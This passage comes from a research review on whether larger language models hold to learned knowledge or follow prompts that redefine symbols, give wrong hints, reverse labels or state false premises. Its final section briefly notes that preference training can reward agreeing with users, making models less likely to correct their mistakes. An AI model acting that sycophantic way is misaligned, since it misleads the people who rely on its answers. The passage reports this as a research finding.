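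If the distractor explanation were right, the smallest model would have been guessing and would have scored about 50% on every row, but it did so only on Memo Trap. On the other two tasks it may have passed by copying. Resisting Correction requires only copying, and in the π question the right answer, 4, is the first digit of a number that has just appeared in the prompt. Even the smallest Gopher model, with 44 million parameters, scored above 50% on Redefine. A model that small is unlikely to have worked out what would follow if π were 462. More likely, its expectations about π were too weak to keep it from copying a digit it had just read.

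Strong priors therefore explain the high scores of small models on these two tasks better than the distractor explanation does. They don't explain why scores on Resisting Correction rose again. McKenzie and colleagues considered that trend hard to predict, because larger models might learn when to give the prompt more weight, or further training might make the familiar answers even stronger. The two explanations also overlap. Jason Wei and colleagues describe the distractor task in Redefine as using a symbol's common definition, which is what a strong prior would make a model do. They call their list of distractor tasks speculative and didn't test the distractor explanation directly.

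The recovery was also incomplete, since the largest PaLM still did worse than the smallest on Resisting Correction and Memo Trap. Parameter count doesn't fully explain the drop between the two smallest models, because Google trained the 1-billion-parameter model on 40 billion tokens and the others on 780 billion.

Scores on Redefine kept falling with model size up to the largest PaLM, but adding one worked example to the prompt removed the trend. The largest model's score rose from 44.1% to 69.1%, and all four sizes scored within five points of each other. Because of an error in the data the contest had released, an early version of the paper reported that scores still fell with model size when the example was added.

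This result suggests that the largest model's prior was fairly easy to override once the prompt made the task clear. A base model has probably seen few documents in which somebody redefines π and then sticks to the new value. One example in the prompt is evidence that this is such a document. Examples helped less in the original contest, where they raised Gopher's scores on Redefine and those of Anthropic's base models on Memo Trap, but scores still fell as the models got larger.

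Reasoning also helped. Jason Wei and colleagues gave PaLM the same example with and without the intermediate reasoning steps. Adding the steps raised the largest model's score from 65.9% to 82.5% on Memo Trap and from 65.3% to 71.4% on Redefine. The smallest model did far worse with the steps, probably because it was too weak to reason this way.

### TruthfulQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans had already reported inverse scaling in 2021 with TruthfulQA, a test made up of questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. According to *Think Before You Lie* (2026), the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J was 17% less truthful on the test than the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo.

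Larger models probably did worse because people often write down these misconceptions, and a larger model is better at predicting what people write. McKenzie and colleagues call this unwanted imitation and treat it as a separate cause from strong priors. A small model may avoid a popular myth only because it hasn't learned it. *HalluLens* (2025) points out that a model can score well for truthfulness by saying nothing useful, so the test also rates how informative answers are. Some of the official answers are wrong or out of date.

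Larger models initially did worse on TruthfulQA, but this inverse scaling didn't last. Jason Wei and colleagues cite later results in which scores fell and then rose again as models grew, and McKenzie and colleagues cite work at Anthropic in which preference training reversed the trend.

TruthfulQA mainly tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and its questions don't need a false premise to do that. For example, "What happens if you crack your knuckles?" assumes nothing false, but a model may reply with the myth that it causes arthritis. Still, TruthfulQA is closer than the prize tasks to correcting a user's mistake, because in both cases the model has to state the truth rather than repeat something people often say.

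Redefine tests nearly the opposite of rejecting a false premise. A model scores low when it fails to suppose something on request, so a low score doesn't mean that larger models would be better at catching a sincere mistake about π. Resisting Correction is a little closer to a test of catching mistakes, because a model that changes "prios" to "priors" has fixed a real error, even though the instructions ruled that out.

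### How newer models do

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues reran nine of the prize tasks on three reasoning models: Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They varied how long each model reasoned, not how large it was, so their results don't show whether the earlier trends continue in larger models. Performance mostly stayed level or improved with more reasoning. All three models got better at Resisting Correction, and on Redefine Claude improved while the OpenAI models stayed about the same. The exception was Memo Trap, where OpenAI's models improved but Claude did worse when it reasoned than when it answered directly. Reasoning for longer didn't lower Claude's score any further.

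In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) gave all 1,244 Redefine questions to newer models. GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0%.

When the same questions were asked without the redefinitions, both GPT models used the usual meaning on about 98% of them. Their priors about these symbols were therefore about as strong as the test could detect, yet the models could still set them aside when the prompt redefined the symbols. So a strong prior doesn't have to cause failure on this task. The results don't show how much of the improvement comes from size, because these models also differ from PaLM in their training.

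Memorised text still causes problems like those in Memo Trap, at least when models answer without extended reasoning. For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 popular riddles to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, and the answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, three days after he arrived. Nine recent models answered 84.9% of the original riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People answered 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions correctly.

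To test whether memorisation caused the errors, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. The strong-prior explanation predicts this effect, which appeared here in models far more capable than those in the contest. Its strength varied between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest overall accuracy (91%), also had the smallest drop in accuracy from the original riddles to the altered ones.

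Other text in the prompt can also undo a redefinition. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to treat one word as if it were another, across 870 ordered pairs of words. If "letter" now means "mouse", the model should say that the cat chased the tiny grey letter. On average, the instruction raised the probability of the new word from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the usual word from 18% to 2%. But adding one ordinary sentence, such as one about a mouse eating crumbs, made the model prefer the usual word again. The same sentence had almost no effect when there was no redefinition. They tested only one model, so their results can't show whether larger models stick to a redefinition more firmly.

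Real documents are harder than the short prompts in Redefine. Wu and Xiao also tested GPT-5.6-terra on questions about commercial contracts, which often give ordinary words special meanings. For example, one contract limits "Trademarks" to the names on an attached list. Without the definitions, the model got 320 of 1,500 questions wrong. Adding them fixed 163 of those answers but made 83 right answers wrong. Some of the remaining errors may come from faulty questions, which another model had drafted, or from definitions that depend on other parts of the contract.

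## Do larger models hold to what they know when the prompt says otherwise?

The prompts in Redefine and Memo Trap include an instruction to depart from the usual answer. A prompt can also contain a false claim, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich", followed by a question about the capital. When the false claim is a single sentence or hint, larger models usually keep the answer they have learned more often than smaller ones do. That advantage can disappear when the prompt includes a fluent passage supporting the claim.

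Keeping the learned answer is better only if the prompt's claim is false and the user wants the truth. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of football's World Cup, which Argentina held until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before that final should accept a prompt that reports the new result.

### Wrong hints in multiple-choice tests

In *Too Big to Fool*, Samsami and colleagues gave ten multiple-choice tests to a smaller and a larger model from each of four families, with a wrong hint added to every question. One question asks why magnets stick to a refrigerator door. The right answer is B, that the door contains iron, but the prompt adds "(hint: the correct answer is A)", where A is that the door is smooth. They counted the option letter to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer.

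The models started from different scores, so the main measure is the relative accuracy drop:

relative drop = (accuracy without hint − accuracy with hint) / accuracy without hint

On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the wrong hints cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 68% to 14%, a relative drop of 79%. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B fell from 82% to 58%, a relative drop of 29%. The table lists the smaller model first and gives relative drops calculated from the published accuracies.

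| Family | Average of ten tests | MMLU | LogiQA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B) | 74%, 54% | 79%, 29% | 47%, 55% |
| Gemma 2 (2B, 9B) | 86%, 70% | 95%, 64% | 75%, 92% |
| Phi-3 (Mini, Medium) | 62%, 49% | 60%, 46% | 32%, 44% |
| Mistral (7B, 8x22B) | 73%, 63% | 58%, 49% | 62%, 68% |

In every family, the larger model did better on average but worse on LogiQA 2, a test of logical reasoning. This may be because it is easier to check a hint against a stored fact than against a chain of reasoning, especially as the models had to choose a letter without writing anything out. Size also helped little on questions too hard for all the models. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, every model scored 4% or less when given the wrong hints.

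Some of the smaller models' losses come from guessing. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, and a wrong hint removes those correct guesses. But guessing can't explain the gap between the Llama models on MMLU. Assuming all their guesses were random, the smaller model could answer about 57% of the questions without guessing, and the larger one about 76%. With the wrong hints, the smaller model still answered about a quarter of those questions correctly, and the larger one about three-quarters.

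Samsami and colleagues also checked whether larger models ignore hints and found that they don't. Correct hints brought nearly all the models close to 100% on nearly all the tests. Llama 70B rose from 42% to 100% on GPQA, so it uses hints on questions it would otherwise get wrong.

In another control, the prompt told the models to choose any option except the correct one. A model that complies should score close to zero. On MMLU, Llama 8B still chose the right answer 43% of the time, but Llama 70B did so only 18% of the time. On ARC, a test of school science, Llama 70B complied less well than Llama 8B. The Gemma models hardly complied at all, and Gemma 9B's accuracy on ARC even rose from 58% to 69%. In general, though, larger models were better both at resisting misinformation and at giving a wrong answer on request.

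The researchers argue that memorised test questions are unlikely to explain the results. When they removed the questions from MMLU and left only the answer options, most models still scored above chance, including one whose developers had kept MMLU out of its training data. The options must therefore contain clues to the answers. A copy of Llama 8B that the researchers had deliberately trained on the test lost accuracy in a similar way as they removed more of each question. However, they didn't report how that copy responded to wrong hints, so this evidence is indirect.

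The two Llama models also differed when they could explain their answers. Samsami and colleagues asked both what `1 << 3` gives in Python, which is 8, and added a hint pointing to 3. The smaller model incorrectly calculated 4, then chose 3 anyway. The larger model first corrected the hint, then answered 8.

All eight models were instruction-tuned, so the results can't show whether pre-training a larger model on more text is enough to produce this resistance or whether it depends on instruction tuning.

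### False statements and irrelevant words

Base models show a similar trend. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, tested seven Cerebras-GPT models with between 111 million and 13 billion parameters. They put different sentences before an unfinished statement such as "The capital of Germany is", and measured how each sentence changed the model's scores for possible next tokens. These raw scores, called logits, become probabilities in a later step. The change is the logit shift:

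Δ = logit with the added text − logit without it

A token's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit, so adding Δ to the logit multiplies the token's odds by e^Δ against any token whose logit stays the same.

When the added sentence was false, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich", it raised the logit of the false answer by an average of 9.69 in the smallest model and 2.30 in the largest, which has 13 billion parameters. These increases correspond to multiplying the false answer's unnormalized probability by about 16,000 and 10.

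The shifts roughly follow a power law:

Δ = a × N^b

Here N is the number of parameters, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. For false statements b is −0.33, so a model with ten times the parameters has a shift a little under half as large. For a random word, such as "Calculator", b is +0.22, so the shift grows with size, from 0.82 in the smallest model to 1.97 in the largest. This raises the multiplier from about 2 to about 7. True but irrelevant sentences, such as "Dolphins are mammals", also had more effect on larger models. Kukreja and colleagues found the same opposing trends in the Pythia family, with exponents of −0.26 for false statements and +0.16 for random words.

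The multiplier of 16,000 overstates how much the false statement changes the answer, because the statement also makes the right answer, "Berlin", more likely, probably by showing that the text is about German cities. The odds of the false answer against the right one account for both changes. The false statement multiplied those odds by about 670 in the smallest model and about 3 in the largest. After the statement, the false answer was about 250 times as likely as the right one in the smallest model, while the right answer was about 3 times as likely as the false one in the largest. Most of this improvement came among the smaller models, and by this measure the Cerebras-GPT model with 1.3 billion parameters resisted the false statement about as well as the one with 13 billion.

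A random word in the prompt rarely changes the answer, even in a large model. The 13-billion-parameter model still favoured the right answer over the random word by about 3,800 to 1. The extra copying could matter more when a model doesn't already strongly favour one answer.

Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models have stronger tendencies both to copy words from the prompt and to filter out claims that conflict with stored knowledge. Only copying applies to a random word, but when the prompt contains a false claim, filtering increasingly outweighs copying as models grow. They measured only the models' outputs, so they haven't shown that copying and filtering are separate processes inside the model.

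Fouilhé and colleagues provide some support for this account. They told Pythia models that a country's capital was a particular wrong city, or that it was *not* that city, and then asked for the capital. The 160-million-parameter model preferred the wrong city to the right one about 96% of the time after either statement, so it was mostly copying. The 12-billion-parameter model preferred the wrong city 51% of the time after the false statement but only 9% after the denial.

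### How well the model has learned the fact

If larger models resist false claims because they have learned the facts better, they should resist most when those facts appear often in their training text. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, tested this with 62,992 prompts, such as a statement that the capital of Poland is London followed by a question about Poland's capital. They counted how often each country and city appeared in the Pythia models' training text.

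The models kept the learned capital more often for countries that appeared more often in the training text. They were also less likely to adopt a false capital that was common in that text, such as Beijing, than a rare one, such as Palikir. As the models got larger, up to 2.8 billion parameters, they began to keep the learned answer for the most common countries first, and then for rarer ones.

This resistance doesn't seem to come from a general check on whether a claim is true. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, Yu and colleagues changed the strength of one attention head, a small component that carries information between parts of the text. The model then gave the learned capital on 4% of prompts, down from 43%, and the false one on 86%, up from 26%. The head seems to promote words related to geography specifically, and the same change didn't work on a broader set of facts.

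Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measured how far a piece of context moves all of a model's answers, including when neither the old nor the new answer wins outright. Their persuasion score is

Σ p(a | c, q) × log [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

where the sum runs over possible answers a to a question q, with and without the context c. The score is 0 if the context changes nothing. If it moves a model from 99% Warsaw and 1% London to 50% each, the score is about 1.6. Averaging over many contexts gives the susceptibility of a name, such as "Poland", for that question.

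Du and colleagues compared real names with invented ones in six Pythia models. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, answers about real names were significantly less susceptible to the prompt for 73 of 122 kinds of open question. The difference generally grew with model size, and there was no significant difference in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters. Susceptibility correlated only weakly (−0.23) with how often a name and its answer appeared together in the training text, so frequency does not explain most of the variation.

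*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were less likely to accept a prompt's claims about facts that change over time or that people dispute, and that these traits predicted acceptance better than a fact's popularity did. This is inconvenient for users, because prompts most often need to update facts that change.

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the capitals test on 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters, and added five other kinds of fact. Larger models gave the learned answer more often, with an overall correlation of 0.53. Part of this trend is due to larger models having learned more facts. For example, Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't identify who wrote the books in the test even without a false claim in the prompt, so they had no learned answer to give. The correlation with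 size was weakest for capitals (0.48) and official languages (0.43), which nearly every model above 1.4 billion parameters had learned well. For the other four kinds of fact, it was between 0.77 and 0.81.

The trend reversed above 2.8 billion parameters, the largest size Yu and colleagues tested. The share of prompts on which Pythia preferred the false capital fell from 96% at 160 million parameters to 29% at 2.8 billion, then rose to 54% at 6.9 billion and was 51% at 12 billion.

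In the 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, the effect of frequency disappeared. Their training text was about 120 times as large as Pythia's, so they may have learned even the rare countries thoroughly. Qwen's training text isn't public, so Fouilhé and colleagues estimated frequency from a general word list, and the estimate may be wrong.

### Wording and evidence can matter more than size

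Small changes in wording can reverse the result. After a false statement about a capital, Qwen3 14B preferred the capital it had learned 95% of the time when the prompt continued in forms like "Of course, the capital of Poland is", but never when it continued in forms like "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The question format may make the text look like a reading exercise, in which the right answer is the one just given.

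Differences like this help explain why Kukreja and colleagues found a smooth trend in Pythia, while Fouilhé and colleagues found a reversal. Kukreja and colleagues measured how far a statement moved the scores in unfinished sentences about 47 kinds of fact. Fouilhé and colleagues counted which capital the model favoured in a question-and-answer format. A statement can move the scores less in a larger model and still change the answer more often, if the two answers' scores started closer together or the format favours the answer in the prompt.

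Every model followed the false claim more often when Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it. The table shows how often the Qwen3 base models gave the false answer across all six kinds of fact.

| Parameters | After one false sentence | After a fluent false passage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 89% | 95% |
| 1.7 billion | 77% | 96% |
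| 4 billion | 61% | 95% |
| 8 billion | 39% | 97% |
| 14 billion | 40% | 96% |

The larger models lose their advantage in the last column. When the prompt contained no false claim, the largest of these models answered 64% of the questions correctly and the smallest answered 28%, so the largest must have followed the passage on many facts it knew.

The same reason may explain why earlier studies disagreed. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two experiments. In one, which only swapped the names in a passage, models kept the learned answer 47% of the time. In the other, which used fluent false passages, models followed the passage 96% of the time. The paper attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence.

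Some studies find that larger models are easier to mislead. *ConflictBank* (2024) contains millions of claims paired with supporting evidence, including misinformation and out-of-date facts. According to a summary in *MillStone* (2025), larger models were more susceptible to this conflicting information than smaller ones in the same family. This fits the worry that models that are better at learning from a prompt may also be easier to mislead with one, though a bare hint gives them much less to use than a claim with supporting evidence.

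Several consistent examples of a false rule can have a similar effect. Li and colleagues scored how often models chose the textbook answer over the one implied by the examples. Among Qwen3 base models, the score fell slightly, from 27.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 24.1% at 14 billion. Removing the examples raised the score by about 30 points on average, whereas removing only the sentence that stated the rule raised it by about 8.

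Much stronger models can also follow a plausible false passage. *Task Matters* (2025) tested GPT-5.2 on questions it was supposed to answer from its own knowledge. Its accuracy was 89.2% without a conflict, 71.8% when the prompt included an implausible false passage, and 33.7% when the false passage was plausible. The model was much better at setting aside false text that seemed unlikely, which resembles GPT-4o's higher rejection rate for improbable political scenarios.

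Recognising that a claim is false doesn't stop a model from using it when the task calls for it. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) asked models to turn structured data into text, including data with deliberately false facts about Czech and Slovak topics. Larger models were better at judging which data were true. But the judge model that agreed best with human ratings scored texts based on false data only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale than texts based on true data. Another judge model's scores showed an effect three to four times as large, which is still small.

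## Can larger models reason from a premise they know to be false?

Models sometimes need to follow a premise that contradicts what they have learned, such as when the prompt gives examples of an unusual rule or the user asks them to suppose something false. Larger models are often better at this than smaller ones, even though they have usually learned the ordinary rule more firmly. Many models still reason less accurately from false premises than from true ones, and differences in training can matter more than differences in size.

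### Examples with reversed labels

In a 2023 study of in-context learning, Jerry Wei and colleagues gave models simple sorting tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative, whether two questions mean the same thing, or whether a comment is hate speech. Each prompt contained 16 examples of each label, followed by a new item for the model to label. The researchers then reversed the labels on an increasing share of the examples, until every positive review in the prompt was labelled "negative" and every negative one "positive".

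They still scored the answers against the true labels. A model that normally gets 90% right will still score about 90% if it ignores the reversed examples. If the examples merely confuse it, its score will fall towards 50%, the same as guessing. If it adopts the reversed rule, it will score about 10%, because it will mislabel the items it would otherwise have got right. Accuracy well below 50% therefore indicates that a model has followed the examples.

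Small models barely changed their answers, and many stayed above 50% accuracy on the original labels even when every label was reversed. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it followed the reversed rule on up to 77.5% of items. Google's base PaLM models fell as low as 31%. PaLM is better for comparing sizes because its three versions had the same training data, whereas OpenAI hadn't disclosed the size of text-davinci-002.

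The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, was an exception, as its accuracy fell only to about 50%. On some tasks it did no better than chance even when the labels were correct, so it may not have learned the ordinary rule well enough to reverse it. Another exception was the task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones, where accuracy dropped for every model, including the small ones. The researchers couldn't explain why.

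The larger models did better at the ordinary tasks and also departed further from the ordinary answers when the examples required it. In the made-up example of "fonder" and "heavy", by contrast, the model's preference for the usual word grew faster than its response to the prompt. The difference may be because 32 consistent examples are much stronger evidence of an unusual rule than a single instruction is.

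### Examples with meaningless labels

A model can fail the reversed-label test because it can't learn a new rule from examples or because it can't override the old one. To separate these causes, Jerry Wei and colleagues replaced "negative" and "positive" with "foo" and "bar". The model still has to learn the rule from the examples, but the labels no longer contradict anything it had already learned.

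Larger models were better at this too. Switching to meaningless labels lowered their accuracy only a little in most model families, but lowered small models' accuracy much more. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored close to chance with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, but well above chance with 540 billion. Larger models also gained more from extra examples. Numbers, letters and names of fruit worked about as well as the labels "foo" and "bar".

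Reversed labels were almost always harder than meaningless ones, especially for medium-sized models. On film reviews, OpenAI's text-curie-001 scored 94% in one test with meaningless labels, but did as much as 74 percentage points worse at following reversed labels. It could learn a rule from examples, so its trouble with reversed labels came from what it already associated with "positive" and "negative".

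### Training can weaken or restore the ability

Instruction tuning made PaLM better at learning meaningless labels but worse at following reversed ones. With meaningless labels, the 8-billion-parameter model gained 9.6 points from instruction tuning and almost caught up with the 62-billion-parameter base model. But when all the labels were reversed, no instruction-tuned model (Flan-PaLM) fell clearly below 50%, even with 540 billion parameters. Jerry Wei and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning helps a model learn from examples but strengthens its reliance on the ordinary meanings of labels even more.

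This may depend on the kind of tuning. OpenAI also trained text-davinci-002 to follow instructions, and that model followed reversed labels better than any base PaLM model did.

One remedy is to train models on tasks whose labels have no useful meaning. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) took 22 sets of classification tasks, removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary words, numbers or strings of letters. A model can solve such a task only by learning from the examples. They trained Flan-PaLM on these tasks for at most a few thousand steps, without showing it any reversed labels.

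They then tested the models on new tasks with reversed labels, this time counting the reversed answer as correct. Accuracy rose by 26.5 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, 33.7 for the 62-billion one and 34.0 for the 540-billion one. This brought the models back to about the level of base PaLM or slightly above it, but their average accuracy was still no better than guessing because the instruction-tuned models had started far below 50%. The models also had less evidence to work from, since these prompts had only four examples of each label instead of the 16 used in the original experiment.

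Symbol tuning also made up for some differences in size. On tasks with meaningless labels, the tuned 8-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the untuned 62-billion-parameter one. But tuning lowered the small model's scores by 6 to 7 points on tasks with ordinary labels, while the larger models improved slightly.

### How many examples do small models need?

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the reversed-label test on eight newer models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters, and concluded that models of this size can't adopt a reversed rule. The paper's main measure, the "semantic override rate", doesn't support this conclusion. It counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed one. No answer can match both, so the rate is zero for any model, however well it follows the examples.

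The ordinary accuracy figures are more informative. The table shows how often models gave film reviews their true labels when all the examples had reversed labels.

| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 78.5% | 83.4% | 66.4% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 86.6% | 76.4% | 68.6% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B, instruction-tuned | 84.0% | 79.2% | 73.5% | 66.9% |
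| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 87.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% | 81.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 90.1% | 85.0% | 73.0% | 63.0% |

With eight examples, most of the models followed the reversed rule on some items and the ordinary rule on others. Only the base Llama model scored well below 50%. Its instruction-tuned version scored 10 points higher, which fits the Flan-PaLM results. Size made no consistent difference among the Gemma models.

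Accuracy was still falling at eight examples, the most these models were given, so they might have adopted the reversed rule if they had seen more. Jerry Wei and colleagues gave four times as many for a task with two labels. Krishna Kumar's prompts also began with an ordinary instruction to classify the review as positive or negative, which contradicted the examples.

Other work suggests that small models can sometimes learn reversed labels. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), models with 1.2 billion and 1.3 billion parameters did so on some tasks. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes a model that adopted reversed labels for financial news, but needed many more examples than it did to adopt a persona. Size may therefore affect how many examples a model needs, as well as whether it can follow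 a reversed rule at all.

### Supposing something false

A user can also state the false premise outright. Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, gave five models sentences such as "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them. Families would feed cats with", and compared the probabilities of "cabbages" and "fish". On a large set of such sentences, GPT-3 preferred the word that fitted the false premise (here, "cabbages") 71.3% of the time. This fell to 2.5% when the first sentence was true, for example when it said that cats are carnivores. For GPT-2, a much smaller model, the figures were 53.7% and 29.5%.

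A model could pass this test without reasoning if the word "vegetarians" made "cabbages" more likely. The researchers checked for this by starting the second sentence with "In reality", which makes "fish" the right answer again. GPT-3's preference for "cabbages" fell from 71.3% to 28.0%, while GPT-2's barely moved, from 53.7% to 51.9%. GPT-3 therefore distinguished the supposition from reality to some extent, while GPT-2 mostly reacted to the nearby word. On a smaller set of handwritten sentences, though, GPT-3's preference fell only from 68.8% to 56.2%.

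In all five models, the supposition had a stronger effect for facts that the model had learned more firmly. Li, Yu and Ettinger suggest that a model trained on many sentences about cats eating fish has probably also been trained on more sentences that suppose they don't. Alternatively, a model may need to have learned a lot about cats and vegetarians to work out what a vegetarian cat would eat.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* tested longer reasoning by changing the rules of 11 familiar tasks. Models had to add numbers in base 9, for example, where 27 + 62 = 100, and run programs in a version of Python that counts list items from one instead of zero. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 all did worse under the changed rules, and some arithmetic scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The paper also used simpler questions, such as which number follows another in base 9, to check that the models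 had understood a rule. GPT-4 usually answered these correctly but still did worse on the main task.

For most tasks, the models that did best under the usual rules also did best under the changed ones. The main exception was a test of compass directions, in which GPT-4 scored highest with the usual directions but lost the most accuracy when they changed. The developers hadn't disclosed the models' sizes, so the study can't show how size affects either score.

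The models may also score lower under a changed rule because they have had less practice with it, not because it conflicts with a belief. They did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer.

Later work compared sizes on hypothetical questions that don't contradict any known fact. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) includes maths problems in which a model must work out what would have happened if a detail had been different. Among Qwen 2.5 models, accuracy rose from 9.0% with 1.5 billion parameters to 39.0% with 7 billion and 73.1% with 32 billion, but was no higher with 72 billion. This suggests that larger models are better at hypothetical reasoning itself, at least up to a certain size.

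Larger models have a smaller advantage when a new rule contradicts something they have learned. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), such rules reduced a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 64.2% to 36.0% and a 7-billion-parameter model's from 74.8% to 41.2%. The larger model's lead shrank from about 11 percentage points to about 5.

### Logic with unbelievable conclusions

Logic problems help isolate the effect of belief, because the same form of argument can have a true or a false conclusion. "All birds can fly, and all pigs are birds, so all pigs can fly" is a valid argument, even though its premises and conclusion are false. A model that relies on whether the conclusion is believable will wrongly call it invalid.

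*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compared 14 models on short arguments of this type. In some, the logically correct verdict matched the one a reader would expect from the conclusion alone, and in others it didn't. A model that judged arguments only by whether their conclusions were believable would score 100% on the first kind and 0% on the second.

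| Model | Logic and belief agree | Logic and belief conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 62.0% | 41.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.6% |

Accuracy on the conflicting arguments didn't rise steadily with size among the Llama models, although these come from three different releases. GPT-OSS-20B did far better than Llama 3.3 70B with less than a third of the parameters, so its training must have made a large difference. GPT-OSS-20B is a reasoning model, but training a model to reason is evidently not enough on its own, because Qwen3-Next is also a reasoning model and did only slightly better than the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

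Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, found a similar gap across 11 models and six sets of reasoning problems. Average accuracy was 72% when the problems agreed with the models' knowledge and 58% when they conflicted with it, even though the prompts told the models to ignore whether statements were factually correct. Even a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters had a gap of 20 points. Longer chains of reasoning didn't widen the gap much, which suggests that the models didn't simply lose track of the premise over many steps. The gap exceeded 30 points for some arguments involving negation.

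### Working out what else would change

Many suppositions require a model to set aside one fact while still using others. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives the example "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" The model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. If it ignores the premise, it will answer "France", and if it stops using its own knowledge altogether, it can't connect the tower to Paris.

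In one study, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking answered yes-or-no questions about causes. Both did well when the prompt repeated something they had learned, such as that heavy rain causes flooding. When the prompt contradicted their knowledge, their accuracy fell to nearly 50%, about the same as guessing. In one example, the premise is that excessive rain makes deserts expand, and the question is whether excessive rain promotes the growth of cacti. The intended answer is presumably yes, but a careful reader might hesitate, so some of these errors may be due to unclear questions. Additional training on 160 examples helped only slightly.

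Open-ended questions are harder still, because a model has to choose the relevant consequences itself. For *The Illusion of What If* (2026), Wang, Du and colleagues asked six models 220 questions such as "What if smartphones had never been widely adopted?" GPT-5.4 graded the answers for sound causal reasoning and for meeting each question's requirements, and its overall scores had a correlation of 0.83 with human scores. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1.

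A model can accept a premise and still explain its consequences badly. In every model's weaker answers, gaps in causal reasoning were more common than drift away from the premise. Among GPT-5.5's weaker answers, 49.3% had causal gaps and 14.5% drifted. Claude drifted in 30.3% of its weaker answers, and the other four models drifted in 35.5% to 38.8%.

### Keeping a belief while setting it aside

A model that gives an answer it would normally treat as false may still have the correct answer in its internal computation. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, showed this with prompts in which all eight examples had the label "cat", followed by a description of a dog. Six base models with up to 8 billion parameters answered "dog" at most 12% of the time. Liu then converted the intermediate calculations of Llama 3.2 1B into predictions, layer by layer. In the middle layers, "dog" was ahead of "cat"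 for nearly every item, but by layer 14 of 16, "cat" was ahead for all of them.

Copying a label that appears in every example is much easier than learning a reversed rule, which helps explain why even these small models did it so readily. Their copying shows that a prompt can override a model's answer without erasing the information behind it, but it isn't evidence that the models were reasoning from a false premise.

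Asking a model to state its belief can even make the belief easier to set aside. Joishy and colleagues first asked models whether a conclusion was factually believable, then asked separately whether it followed from the premises. This cut the average gap between problems that agreed with the models' knowledge and problems that conflicted with it from 14 points to 7. Asking both questions in a single prompt did not help.

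For the strongest models, a clear request may be enough, at least on tasks as simple as Redefine, where GPT-6-astra's score was nearly perfect.

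## What do instruction tuning and preference training change?

Post-training can teach a model to say that a false premise is wrong, as tuning did for MACAW on FalseQA. It can also reward the model for agreeing with the user, which makes the model less likely to correct the user's mistakes. Which effect is stronger depends heavily on the training data, and two models of the same size can differ as much in how they respond to false premises as the smallest and largest models in one family.

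### Early evidence on sycophancy and size

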